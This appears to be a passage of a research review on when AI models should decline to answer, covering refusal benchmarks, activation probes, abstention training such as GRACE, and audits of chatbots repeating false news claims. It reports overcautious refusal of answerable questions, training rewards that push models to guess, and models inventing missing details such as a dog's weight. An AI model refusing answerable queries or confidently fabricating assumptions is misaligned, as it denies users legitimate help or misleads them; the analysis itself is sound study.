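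In RefusalBench, Muhamed and colleagues let Claude-4-Sonnet use up to 4,096 thinking tokens, and its refusal accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. The standard error of its score is at least 1.4 points on either test set, even if all the items are independent, so a gain that small could easily be due to chance.

The test covered one model, Claude-4-Sonnet, with a fairly small reasoning budget of roughly 3,000 words at most. The model may not have used all of it, since a single short passage leaves little to work through. The result is good evidence that a modest amount of reasoning did not fix this model's refusals, but weak evidence about other models or about a system that spends far longer comparing documents.

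Reasoning models had both the best and the worst refusal accuracy of the nine main models on ten passages, so these results don't show that reasoning helps. DeepSeek-R1, the full reasoning model behind the distilled version, had the best accuracy, and o4-mini had the worst. DeepSeek-R1 also had the third smallest gap of the nine.

On ten passages, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest scores for contradictions (68.6%) and false premises (77.7%), both of which a model can find by comparing statements one by one. But the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, had the lowest scores for ambiguity (10.1% and 16.5%). A model that settles on one interpretation early can reason carefully from it without reconsidering the other.

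That account fits the ten-passage results, but DeepSeek-R1 had the highest ambiguity score of the nine models on single passages, at 47.1%. The ten-passage set also has only 79 ambiguous items that models should refuse. Testing one model with and without reasoning on each kind of flaw would better show where reasoning helps.

### Asking small models to reason about sufficiency

Ordinary models can also reason when prompted to, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. In GRAB-RAG, the paired experiment with planted answers, Setiawan asked three small models to analyse whether the context was sufficient, reason step by step and then decide whether to answer. The table gives the share of misleading contexts for which the models gave an answer under this prompt and under a plain instruction to abstain.

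| Model | Natural Questions: plain | Natural Questions: step by step | HotpotQA: plain | HotpotQA: step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 43.1% | 25.7% | 13.6% | 6.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.3% | 74.3% | 27.9% | 30.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 70.3% | 19.4% | 18.8% |

The average fell from 41.6% to 37.8%, and Phi-4-mini accounts for the entire improvement. The average for the other two models rose slightly, from 48.2% to 48.6%.

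Setiawan also checked questions that a model had answered correctly from supportive passages under the plain instruction. With step-by-step reasoning and the same passages, the models declined 5.3% of these questions. When two of the five passages were unhelpful, the share they declined rose from 8.7% to 11.5%. Setiawan therefore attributes most of the extra caution to over-abstention rather than better detection of false passages.

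The reply format may have made the result understate what reasoning can do. Every reply had to follow a fixed template with four fields, which Setiawan lists as the decision, the answer, a confidence score and the reasoning. If the models filled in the fields in that order, they wrote the reasoning after the decision, so it could not have influenced the decision.

Even if the model had reasoned in the right order, it would have had little evidence to use, because a context with a planted answer counts as sufficient. The experiment shows that reasoning about sufficiency doesn't identify a false passage. It cannot show whether reasoning would help a model find a contradiction between two passages, where the evidence is in the text.

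### Why a better problem-solver might refuse less

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the rewards used to train reasoning models are the cause. Developers often reward a model for reaching a correct final answer to a mathematics or coding problem. If every training problem has an answer, the model never learns that declining can be right. Kalai and colleagues make a similar argument about benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know".

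The most direct evidence for this comes from the last stage of Tülu's training, which used such rewards. Abstention fell as predicted, by 2 percentage points in the smaller model and 1 point in the larger, but these drops are much smaller than the 20 and 28 points in the reasoning models.

DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1 were trained to reason by imitating reasoning written by another model, not through rewards. They may have copied a habit that rewards had created in the original model, or they may have developed it from seeing thousands of worked solutions and hardly any refusals. Either way, a training set in which nearly every problem has a solution seems a better explanation than the reward step alone.

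A model may also assume missing information when it reasons. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of someone who asks how much Prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without stating its weight. A model might assume that the dog weighs 10 kg and calculate a dose of 50 mg. The arithmetic would be right, and the reply could look more convincing than a quick guess. The researchers report that reasoning models often invented missing details this way, as s1.1 did on a mathematics problem.

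The same could happen with documents. A model that has the pay of only two employees out of fifty might assume that they are typical and report their average as the average for all fifty. But Kirichenko and colleagues support this explanation with examples and do not count how often it occurs, so it is unclear how much of the drop it accounts for.

Models sometimes seem to detect that information is missing but answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of uncertainty when they marked the reasoning along with the final replies than when they marked the replies alone. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can internally recognize, to some extent, whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain explicitly. If so, part of the problem is that models don't turn doubt into a refusal.

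However, doubt in the reasoning is an unreliable sign of abstention. Developers built s1.1 to write "Wait" and question its own work, so it also expresses doubt about questions it can answer. Counting the reasoning as part of the reply made detecting abstention less precise, especially for s1.1.

Size may have a different drawback because a larger model remembers more facts. It can therefore answer more questions when the evidence is missing from the documents, and RefusalBench counts those answers as missed refusals. RefusalBench's single-passage set comes from Natural Questions. Kirichenko and colleagues left out a version of that dataset because they found that many of its questions could be answered without the documents.

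AbstentionBench contains some evidence that knowledge can help or hurt abstention, depending on the question. On arithmetic problems with missing information, more accurate models tended to abstain more. Recognising that a calculation lacks a number probably takes much the same skill as doing the calculation. On questions whose answers had changed since the models' training, more accurate models abstained less, presumably because they had learned an answer and did not detect that it was out of date.

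Most flaws in retrieved documents seem closer to the arithmetic case, because the model can find them by reading carefully. Better models should therefore be better at detecting contradictions and missing facts, if they stick to the documents and have been trained to act on what they find.

### Prompts and newer models

Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's question, could make both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often. The prompt described situations in which a model should not give a definite answer, and it did not significantly reduce precision. The researchers doubt that it fixes the underlying problem, but it is an easy improvement for a developer who already uses a reasoning model.

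Differences in prompting may also help explain why the reasoning models in RefusalBench had no consistent disadvantage. Every model in that test received a list of possible flaws and a code for each, whereas models in the main comparison in AbstentionBench received no such warning. A reasoning model that has learned to always produce an answer might do quite well when "contradiction" is one of the answers it can give.

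The controlled comparisons of size and reasoning described here all use models from 2024 and 2025, which are far weaker than the leading systems of late 2026. Tests of newer models give some reason to doubt that general progress alone will solve the problem. In FDARxBench, for example, GPT-5.2 was no better than GPT-4o-mini at avoiding false refusals. But the two models differ in size, training and reasoning, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of any one of these. To isolate the effect of reasoning, a tester would have to run the same 2026 model at several reasoning settings on the same documents and report both false and missed refusals.

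## Internal signals and training experiments

A model that answers a question it should have declined may still have detected the flaw in the retrieved documents. If it did, developers need to get it to act on what it detects; if not, they need to teach it to find flaws. Replies alone can't show whether the model detected the flaw, so some researchers examine its activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes a text.

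They often use a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes those numbers as input. The researchers run the model on questions with known labels, record the activations at one layer and fit a weight to each number. For a new question, the probe estimates the probability that the context does not support an answer:

$$P(\text{unanswerable}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b)}}$$

Here **h** is the list of activations, **w** is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. Training the probe does not change the model. If the probe does well on new questions, the activations contain information about whether the context is sufficient, whatever the model replies.

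### Reading answerability from activations

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, fitted probes to three older models with 11 to 30 billion parameters. Each question came with text that answered it or with text on a similar subject that did not. One prompt only asked for an answer, and another added a hint that the question might be unanswerable. They trained each probe on 800 examples, using the last layer's activations for the first token of the reply.

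The table gives F1 scores for recognising unanswerable questions. The last column, calculated from the item counts, gives the score of a program that refuses every question.

| Questions | Model | Replies, plain prompt | Replies, prompt with hint | Probe, plain prompt | Refusing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Flan-T5 | 37.3% | 91.5% | 89.9% | 66.7% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Flan-UL2 | 46.3% | 92.3% | 90.4% | 66.7% |
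| SQuAD 2.0 | OPT-IML | 43.9% | 85.4% | 82.8% | 66.7% |
| Natural Questions | Flan-T5 | 5.7% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 81.6% |
| Natural Questions | Flan-UL2 | 13.8% | 83.9% | 87.3% | 81.6% |
| Natural Questions | OPT-IML | 21.8% | 85.3% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
| MuSiQue | Flan-T5 | 8.2% | 74.7% | 77.5% | 57.4% |
| MuSiQue | Flan-UL2 | 6.8% | 67.3% | 78.3% | 57.4% |
| MuSiQue | OPT-IML | 17.1% | 54.1% | 75.5% | 57.4% |

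With the plain prompt, the models answered most of the unanswerable questions, even though a probe could often identify them. The high scores on Natural Questions are weak evidence because 69% of its test questions are unanswerable, so refusing every question would score almost as well. On the other two sets, the probes beat that baseline by 16 to 24 percentage points.

The hint closed most of the gap between the probes and the replies. On SQuAD 2.0, all three models did slightly better with the hint than the probes did without it. Much of the apparently hidden knowledge therefore showed up in the replies once the prompt mentioned that a question might be unanswerable. The exception was MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, where the probe beat OPT-IML's hinted replies by 21 points. The hint also reduced exact matches with the correct answer by an average of 7.1% on answerable questions.

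Refusals were often among the candidate replies that the models generated but did not output. Slobodkin and colleagues kept Flan-UL2's three best candidate replies to each SQuAD question and counted a refusal if any of the three was one, which raised F1 from 50.1% to 65.4%. This is consistent with a model that detects some sign of a problem but whose threshold for refusing is too high.

An unhelpful prompt cannot be the main reason models answer many flawed items in RefusalBench, because the prompt there lists every kind of flaw.

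### Missing and conflicting documents

The 2023 probes only separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) added conflicting documents and tested 16 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They took 2,391 questions and replaced the names in the documents with invented ones so that the models could not answer from memory. Each question appeared in three versions, with five documents per version.

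The answerable version contains one document that supports the answer, and the missing version contains none. The conflicting version contains the supporting document and an altered copy that gives a different answer. For each model, the researchers fitted a probe that sorts contexts into these three classes, choosing the layer that worked best on a separate set of questions.

The probes were right 69% to 91% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 33% for guessing. The table shows the share of each class that three of the models and their probes identified correctly, with the models' results averaged over four prompts.

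| Model | Answerable: prompts | Answerable: probe | Missing: prompts | Missing: probe | Conflicting: prompts | Conflicting: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 66% | 69% | 94% | 93% | 58% | 84% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73% | 85% | 66% | 87% | 76% | 94% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 41% | 86% | 97% | 93% | 44% | 90% |

When prompted, OLMo-3.1-32B recognised 97% of the contexts with missing evidence but only 41% of the answerable ones. A probe on its activations recognised 93% and 86%, respectively. A lower threshold for classifying a context as answerable could explain some of the difference, but the probe also found twice as many conflicts as prompting did. The model's activations therefore seem to contain better information about the context than its replies do.

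However, the comparison favours the probes in two ways. The probes were trained on thousands of examples built in the same way as the test items, while the prompted models had no such training. The researchers also limited most replies to 64 tokens, so a model prompted to work step by step could have run out of tokens before giving its decision. The only reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, had 1,024 tokens, and with the best prompt it matched its probe's overall accuracy of 82%. Huq and colleagues nevertheless write that the probes consistently outperformed all the prompts.

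The probes may also be detecting repeated text rather than conflicting answers, because two of the five documents in the conflicting version are nearly identical. A classifier that used only word frequencies scored 36%, but it could not have recognised near-duplicates, so its low score doesn't rule out this possibility. Adding a second copy that gives the same answer as the original would be a good control.

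The missing version has a similar weakness. It contains no supporting document, so a probe could do well by detecting whether any document is closely related to the question. A harder test would keep the right document and delete only the sentence with the answer, as in many RefusalBench items.

In follow-up tests, the probes for four families of models reached 84% to 92% accuracy without further training on RAGTruth, a collection of RAG responses built for studying hallucination. But accuracy fell when the question came before the documents, or when the context contained more than the five documents used in training. A company would have to refit or at least recheck such a probe whenever it changed its prompt or search settings.

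### What probes cannot show about cause

Even a perfect probe would show only that the activations contain some information, not that the model uses it. For example, activations may reflect the length of a passage even if length has no effect on whether the model answers. To find out whether the model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the replies change.

Slobodkin and colleagues erased the signal from one model, Flan-UL2, and tested it on one set of questions, SQuAD. They altered the model's activations as little as possible while making it impossible for a linear classifier to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The model's F1 fell from 50.1% to 31.2%, so the erased information affected its refusals. Exact matches on answerable questions also fell, from 87.1% to 82.0%, which suggests that the edit removed something else as well.

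Huq and colleagues instead copied the activations at one layer from one context into the model's processing of another. In all 11 models tested this way, and for every pair of classes, the probe then predicted the class of the copied context more often. But one would expect the probe's prediction to change when its input does. The models' text changed too, but the signal did not fully explain it.

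A study with a more direct test of behaviour is Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*. For Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, they calculated the average activations for unanswerable questions and subtracted the average for answerable ones:

$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{unanswerable}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{answerable}}$$

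The result is a direction in the model's activation space. The researchers calculated one at several token positions in each layer, added each to the model's activations, and kept the one that most increased the probability of the reply "unanswerable". To classify a new question, they measured how far its activations lay along that direction and compared that value with a threshold.

They then changed the activations along this direction and counted how often the models abstained, averaged over four sets of questions with passages.

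| Change to the activations | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Strong push towards answering | 19.4% | 2.0% |
| Strong push towards abstaining | 96.8% | 95.2% |

This is clear evidence of an effect on the models' willingness to abstain. A strong push along the direction makes them refuse nearly everything, including questions they could answer, so it lowers the threshold for refusal without helping them distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Lavi and colleagues chose the direction for its ability to produce abstentions, which partly guarantees this result. The direction may represent a coming refusal more than the missing evidence that should lead to one.

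The direction was more useful as a detector. For Llama, its average F1 on the dataset that supplied its examples was 83.7%, slightly below an ordinary probe's 86.5%. On unfamiliar datasets, the share of unanswerable questions it caught fell by 7.4% on average, while the probe's share fell by 30.2%. Much of the remaining loss came from the threshold. Once the researchers reset it using labelled examples from the new dataset, the direction performed almost as well as one derived from that dataset.

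The signal worked less well for other reasons to refuse. With a reset threshold, F1 was 71% to 79% on SelfAware, whose unanswerable questions include matters of opinion and unsettled science, but only 59% to 62% on CREPE, which has questions with false assumptions. A direction learned from missing answers is therefore a poor detector of false premises, even though false premises were among the easiest flaws for the models in RefusalBench to detect.

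The researchers checked 100 of the detector's apparent errors by hand and found that 26 had a wrong label and 53 were real failures of the direction.

A detector can still be useful if the model doesn't use the signal by itself. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes ProbeRAG, a system that uses a probe to find conflicting knowledge and guide the model's answer. More accurate probes led to better answers, while a random probe was about as good as none. This supports adding a probe, though the comparison measured answer quality, not whether the model refused at the right time. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which customers of most commercial models don't have.

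### Preference training in OLMo 2

If models already contain some of the information they need, training might teach them to use it. Muhamed and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo 2 on the single-passage set of RefusalBench. One version had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to imitate example replies. The other also had direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of replies to the same prompt to make the preferred reply more probable relative to the other.

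| Parameters | Change in answer accuracy after DPO | Change in refusal accuracy after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | +10.4 points | −4.0 points |
| 7 billion | −4.0 points | +11.6 points |
| 13 billion | +16.2 points | +2.9 points |
| 32 billion | +18.1 points | +0.9 points |
| Average | +10.2 points | +2.8 points |

Muhamed and colleagues write that DPO improved refusal accuracy at every model size, but their chart shows a fall of 4.0 points for the smallest model, and their reported averages confirm the fall. The gain at 32 billion parameters is small enough to be due to chance.

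At 7 billion parameters, refusal accuracy rose by 11.6 points, a 3.4-fold increase. These figures imply a rise from about 5% to about 16%, which is still no better than always refusing and giving missing information as the reason. Answer accuracy fell at this size, so the model may just have become more willing to refuse. At 1 billion parameters, refusal accuracy fell and answer accuracy rose, so that model seems to have become more willing to answer.

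A shift in threshold can't explain the results of the two larger models as easily, because both scores rose for each, though nearly all of the improvement was in answering. The comparison shows that post-training can change refusal, as it did for Tülu in AbstentionBench. It is weak evidence for Muhamed and colleagues' claim that targeted training is the most promising solution, because OLMo's training did not target this skill. They also cite the Claude models' strong results, but those models differ from the others in far more than refusal training.

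### How GRACE rewards abstention

In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge whether their documents were sufficient. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's replies and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

The training data come from HotpotQA and from QASPER, a set of questions about research papers. Both datasets mark the passages that support each answer. The researchers retrieved passages for every question in five ways: by keyword search, by a search that compares meaning, by the same search with a second model reordering the results, at random, and with an "oracle" that always supplies the right passages.

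For each retrieval method, they randomly assigned half of the questions to a sufficient group and half to an insufficient one. In the sufficient group, they replaced the lowest-ranked results with any supporting passages the search had missed. In the insufficient group, they replaced the supporting passages with unhelpful ones. The split differs between retrieval methods, so the same question can appear both with and without its evidence. A model therefore can't succeed by learning which questions to refuse and has to use the documents.

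The model must then choose between two reply formats. It can quote the evidence and answer, or it can indicate that the evidence is insufficient and fall back on its own knowledge. The reward depends on whether that choice was right.

| Reply | Reward if the passages are sufficient | Reward if they are insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Neither format | 0 | 0 |
| Quotes evidence and answers | 1.5 plus a content reward | 0.5 |
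| Indicates insufficient evidence | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The content reward measures how closely the quotation and the answer match the reference texts, with a separate weight for each. The program calculates it only if the model has chosen the correct format, which is why Zhao and colleagues call it "gated". A model that guesses correctly from insufficient passages therefore gets no content reward.

For each question, the model writes eight replies, and the program compares each reply's score with the group's average. If four replies choose the right format and earn 1.5 while four choose the wrong one and earn 0.5, the average is 1. Training then makes the first four more likely and the other four less likely.

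The rewards also imply a threshold. Suppose the probability that the passages are sufficient is *q*, and the model expects a content reward of *R* if they are. Quoting and answering has an expected reward of 0.5 + *q*(1 + *R*), and indicating insufficient evidence has one of 0.5 + (1 − *q*). Answering is therefore the better choice when

$$q > \frac{1}{2+R}$$

If *R* is 0.5, the threshold is 0.4, so the model gains by answering in some cases where the evidence is probably insufficient. That is a low threshold for a product in medicine or law. Developers could raise it by rewarding justified abstentions more.

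### Discrimination or a new threshold

The table compares models trained with GRACE to the same models before that training and to three other methods. A language model judged the replies. An answer from memory counted as an abstention if it came with a warning that the evidence was insufficient, so this test credits a response that RefusalBench would count as an error.

| Model | Further training | QASPER: correct answers | QASPER: justified abstentions | HotpotQA: correct answers | HotpotQA: justified abstentions |
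|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 78.8% | 42.2% | 89.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | ARENA | 73.5% | 20.7% | 90.5% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | TrustAlign | 36.8% | 61.0% | 11.5% | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | SFT on GRACE's data | 62.3% | 67.3% | 84.1% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | GRACE | 74.3% | 74.9% | 91.6% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 70.6% | 30.7% | 27.4% | 89.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT on GRACE's data | 62.8% | 63.0% | 87.5% | 50.5% |
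| Llama-3.1-8B | GRACE | 70.1% | 74.5% | 88.9% | 44.6% |

ARENA, an earlier reinforcement-learning method, uses a reward that does not account for missing evidence. Training Qwen3-4B with ARENA reduced how often it abstained when it should have by about 22 points on both HotpotQA and QASPER. Its rate of correct answers rose by one point on HotpotQA and fell by five on QASPER. The incentive argument of Kalai and colleagues predicts this drop in abstention, which is far larger than the drop of one or two points after Tülu's training on checkable answers.

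However, the two versions used different prompts, and Zhao and colleagues ran each method only once, so the result only suggests that rewarding answers alone reduces refusal. A cleaner test would keep the prompt constant and, in steps, add unanswerable questions to the same training.

TrustAlign, which uses DPO to encourage well-supported answers and refusals, had the opposite problem. On HotpotQA, it raised Qwen3-4B's abstentions to 96.6% but left it with only 11.5% correct answers. Most of that increase must come from refusing indiscriminately.

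GRACE's best result is for Llama-3.1-8B on QASPER, where justified abstentions rose by 44 points and correct answers fell by only half a point. A model that simply refused more often would normally lose more correct answers. But the result doesn't prove that the model got better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, because the table doesn't separate false refusals from wrong answers. Some of the new refusals on answerable questions could have replaced wrong answers.

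On HotpotQA, the same training made Llama abstain half as often when it should have. The original model abstained on 182 of the 204 questions with insufficient evidence but answered only 81 of the other 296 correctly. After training, it abstained on 91 of the first group and answered 263 of the second correctly. The training seems to have corrected extreme caution more than it improved the model's ability to spot missing evidence. Many users would prefer the trained model, but if a wrong answer loses four points and a correct one gains one, its 113 missed refusals could lose 452 points, more than the 263 gained from its correct answers.

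On HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B improved on both measures, but only by 6 correct answers and 11 abstentions. On QASPER, it abstained many more times but gave fewer correct answers, which could be partly due to a shift in its threshold for abstaining.

Supervised fine-tuning on the same data is a fairer baseline for judging what the reward adds. GRACE beat it on both measures for Qwen3-4B on both datasets, and for Llama on QASPER, so the reward seems to help beyond the choice of training examples. But part of the advantage may come from GRACE being able to reason at length before choosing, since the supervised version learned from short templates without any reasoning.

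Using several retrievers mattered less for abstention than one would expect from the design. Zhao and colleagues' Qwen3-4B correctly abstained on 135 HotpotQA questions when trained with the full method and on 127 when trained with only one retriever. It correctly abstained on 122 when trained with a simpler method that paired questions with either only supporting passages or only random unhelpful ones. These differences could easily be due to chance. The simpler method had a clearer effect on the model's quotations, which overlapped 45% with the reference evidence, compared with 70% for the full method.

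### Unfamiliar documents and unfamiliar flaws

Training can also teach a model to refuse for the wrong reason. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) argues that if the reward depends only on whether answers are correct, a model learns to answer the questions it can answer from memory and abstain on the rest, regardless of the retrieved passages. For example, a model that remembers the name of a company's chief executive would be rewarded for giving it even if the documents describe only the company's products.

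The paper tested this concern on NeoQA, which uses invented news stories so that a model can't answer from memory. Four methods that judge sufficiency from a generated answer scored only 0.503 to 0.520 at ranking sufficient evidence above insufficient evidence, where chance is 0.5. The paper proposes using a small separate model instead, which uses only the question and the passages. GRACE avoids part of the problem by basing the reward for abstaining on which passages are present, but this requires training data with the supporting evidence already marked.

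That design does not guarantee that the skill carries over to new material. Zhao and colleagues also trained a model on one of their two sets and tested it on the other. The item counts show that the test questions came from HotpotQA.

| Search method | Original model: correct answers | Trained on the other set: correct answers | Original model: justified abstentions | Trained on the other set: justified abstentions |
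|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of meaning | 89.5% | 90.9% | 60.8% | 59.3% |
| Keywords | 92.2% | 90.3% | 57.2% | 60.1% |
| Comparison of meaning, then reordering | 90.3% | 89.6% | 59.8% | 55.2% |

The trained model and the original perform about equally well, and the original is ahead on both measures in the last row, although the paper describes the trained model as robust and better than the original. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the trained model because the original had three worked examples from HotpotQA in its prompt. Even so, the large gain in abstention that GRACE produced on QASPER did not appear on new questions with the same kind of flaw.

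Other kinds of flaw would probably be harder still. GRACE's insufficient examples all lack supporting passages, and none of its training examples deliberately includes a contradiction, an ambiguous question or a false premise. If a search happened to return both the supporting passage and another with a different revenue figure, the context would still count as sufficient, and the model would earn the full reward for quoting one figure and ignoring the other.

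## What is observed in deployed search and research tools

Audits of commercial products show how often they give bad answers, but the auditors rarely see the documents the model received. They ask a chatbot or search engine questions, grade the replies and check any links, so they test the search, the model and the company's instructions to the model together.

Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave AI search tools an excerpt from a news article and asked for its headline, publisher, date and web address (Fortune, 2025). For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists grade answers to questions about the news. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asks chatbots about false claims in circulation, and its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares two rounds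 of these tests. NewsGuard also worked with the US broadcaster NPR on a test of foreign propaganda, described in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026).

| Audit | Sample | Graders | Treatment of non-answers | Errors | Non-answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tow Center, March 2025 | Eight tools, 200 queries each | The centre's researchers | Separate category | Over 60% of queries | None for ChatGPT, 104 of 200 for Copilot |
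| EBU and BBC, May and June 2025 | Four assistants, 2,709 graded responses | 271 journalists | Excluded | 45% had a significant problem | 17 of 3,113 questions |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | Ten chatbots | NewsGuard's analysts | Failure, in a separate category | 35% repeated a false claim | 0% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | Six chatbots, 30 questions each | NPR | No separate category | About a quarter did not debunk the claim | Not reported |

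The error rates are not comparable. NewsGuard chooses claims known to be false, while the EBU used ordinary questions from the public. The EBU's 45% also counts responses with any significant problem, most often with sources, and only 20% of responses had a significant problem with accuracy.

### Chatbots that stopped declining

NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* classifies each reply as a debunk, a non-response, or misinformation. A debunk refutes the false claim, and a non-response is a reply such as "I cannot provide an answer to this question." A reply that repeats the claim counts as misinformation even if it adds a caution. NewsGuard includes non-responses in its overall fail rate.

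The table also includes a result from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The two August debunk rates were calculated by subtracting the other two groups from the total.

| Month | False claim repeated | Non-response | Debunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard emphasises that the rate of false claims nearly doubled between the two Augusts. But the debunk rate also rose, by 14 percentage points, and the overall fail rate fell from 49% to 35%. The false-claim and debunk rates both rose because the chatbots no longer declined to answer.

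Whether users gained depends on *c*, the penalty for a wrong answer. If debunks count as correct answers and non-responses as refusals, the chatbots' score fell from 33 points per 100 replies in August 2024 to 30 a year later at *c* = 1, and from −21 to −75 at *c* = 4.

The result for July 2025 is the opposite. The chatbots scored 55 points at *c* = 1 and −5 at *c* = 4, both better than in August 2024. A 15-point rise in false claims within a month probably reflects the choice of claims more than a change in the chatbots. In June 2025, when the fail rate was 40%, NewsGuard (2025) noted that reliable information about breaking news was often scarce or late. The fall in non-responses is too large to attribute to the choice of claims, but the doubling of false claims depends heavily on which months one compares.

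NewsGuard attributes the change to web search, which led chatbots to unreliable sites. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that developers had also changed the chatbots to answer more prompts instead of declining, so the audit cannot isolate the effect of search. Some of the earlier non-responses cited a training cut-off or avoided a sensitive subject. These protected users from false claims, but they don't show that the chatbots had judged any documents inadequate.

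Results for single products are even less certain. According to The Decoder, Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024 and repeated almost half of them a year later. Gemini's rate of 16.67% in August 2025 is consistent with 5 false replies out of 30. If so, one more false reply would have raised the rate by over three points.

By January 2026, the average rate had fallen slightly to just over 28% across 11 chatbots and ten new claims, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). In July 2026, the six chatbots in NPR's test debunked about three quarters of the claims, a similar share to that in NewsGuard's test a year earlier. These figures show no clear trend because the claims and tools differed each time.

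### What a reader gets instead of an answer

For the 2026 test, NewsGuard and NPR wrote two questions about each of 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China or Iran, one neutral and one that assumed the narrative was true. For example, after Russia shelled a Ukrainian monastery, they asked why Ukraine had bombed it. All six chatbots rejected the premise.

NPR checked whether each reply began with an accurate answer or a challenge to the premise, whether it analysed the premise or the sources accurately, and whether it reached the right conclusion. A reply counted as a debunk only if it met all three criteria, and otherwise counted as some kind of failure. A reply that said only that the chatbot could not verify the story would presumably fail all three, just like one that confidently repeated the falsehood. This rule is reasonable where a published fact check exists, but the resulting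 scores don't show whether a chatbot tends to decline.

Unlike most audits, the test also measured what readers would find without an AI answer. NPR examined the first page of ordinary search results and counted a failure when the only relevant links repeated the false story uncritically. The chatbots left the stories unchallenged less often than the search results did, while the AI summaries that appear above search results did so more often.

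A search engine can refuse by showing no summary, which still leaves the reader with the links. On these questions, hiding the summaries would have helped readers on average, while sending chatbot users to a search engine would have made things worse. The comparison favors the links because a results page passed if it had at least one sound result, even though a reader might click on a different one.

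Bing showed summaries for fewer than half of the 30 questions, and most of them failed to debunk the story. Google showed summaries for 27 and usually got them right. Showing fewer summaries does not help much unless the engine withholds the inaccurate ones. After NPR told Microsoft about the failures, Bing stopped producing summaries for those queries, which fixes the known cases but gives little indication of how Bing will handle new ones.

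Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the "failed" responses included useful context and links. The first point is fair, since a test of planted falsehoods cannot measure the error rate in ordinary use. The second depends on where the context appears. Meta AI, for instance, attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, but the magazine never published it, and the story came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI mentioned that it had found no official confirmation only in its sixth paragraph and again at the end.

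### One product with three error rates

According to Tow Center results reported by TechSpot, Microsoft's Copilot declined 104 of 200 queries. Of the 96 it answered, 16 answers were completely correct, 14 were partly correct and 66 were completely wrong. Copilot was completely wrong on 33% of all queries and 69% of those it answered. If refusals also count as failures, it failed on 85% of all queries.

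ChatGPT answered all 200 queries, with 28% of its answers completely correct and 57% completely wrong. Copilot declined more than half of the queries and gave far fewer wrong answers (66, against about 114 for ChatGPT), but also far fewer right ones. Only 17% of the answers it gave were completely correct. Refusals should raise this share if a tool declines the queries it is likely to get wrong. Copilot's share was still lower than ChatGPT's, although it might have been even lower without the refusals.

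It is hard to say how many of the 104 refusals were mistakes, because an outside observer cannot tell whether Copilot's search found the article. The excerpts came from real articles, so every query had an answer, but the model was right to decline if the search did not find the article. Better search would fix those cases, while a model that had the article and still declined would need a different threshold for declining.

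Columbia Journalism Review reports that the tools were generally bad at declining to answer, and that paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones. In an earlier Tow Center test of ChatGPT alone, Columbia Journalism Review counted 153 partly or completely wrong responses and only seven that acknowledged a problem.

### Low refusal rates and answerable questions

The EBU study covers the widest range of users. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in 14 languages, and some added local questions. Journalists graded the responses without knowing which assistant had written them. They found significant problems in 76% of Gemini's responses and in 30% to 37% of the other assistants' responses. Much of the gap came from Gemini's sourcing, as 42% of its responses had no direct link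 to a source.

The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%. They would rarely have needed to refuse, because nearly every question had an answer somewhere. The organisers had chosen questions on which the broadcasters had published material, and the broadcasters let the assistants past their technical blocks. The EBU treats the low refusal rate as a sign of over-confidence, citing NewsGuard's results and Kalai and colleagues' argument that tests reward guessing. Better evidence of over-confidence is that a fifth of the answers had significant problems with accuracy.

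The EBU also suggests that assistants become less accurate when they try to answer everything. The BBC's own results do not fit this suggestion well. Between its first test, in December 2024, and the 2025 study, refusals fell from 13 to 1, and the share of responses with significant accuracy problems also fell, from 31% to 25%. The questions and product versions differed, so these results do not refute the suggestion, but they show that fewer refusals do not always come with more errors.

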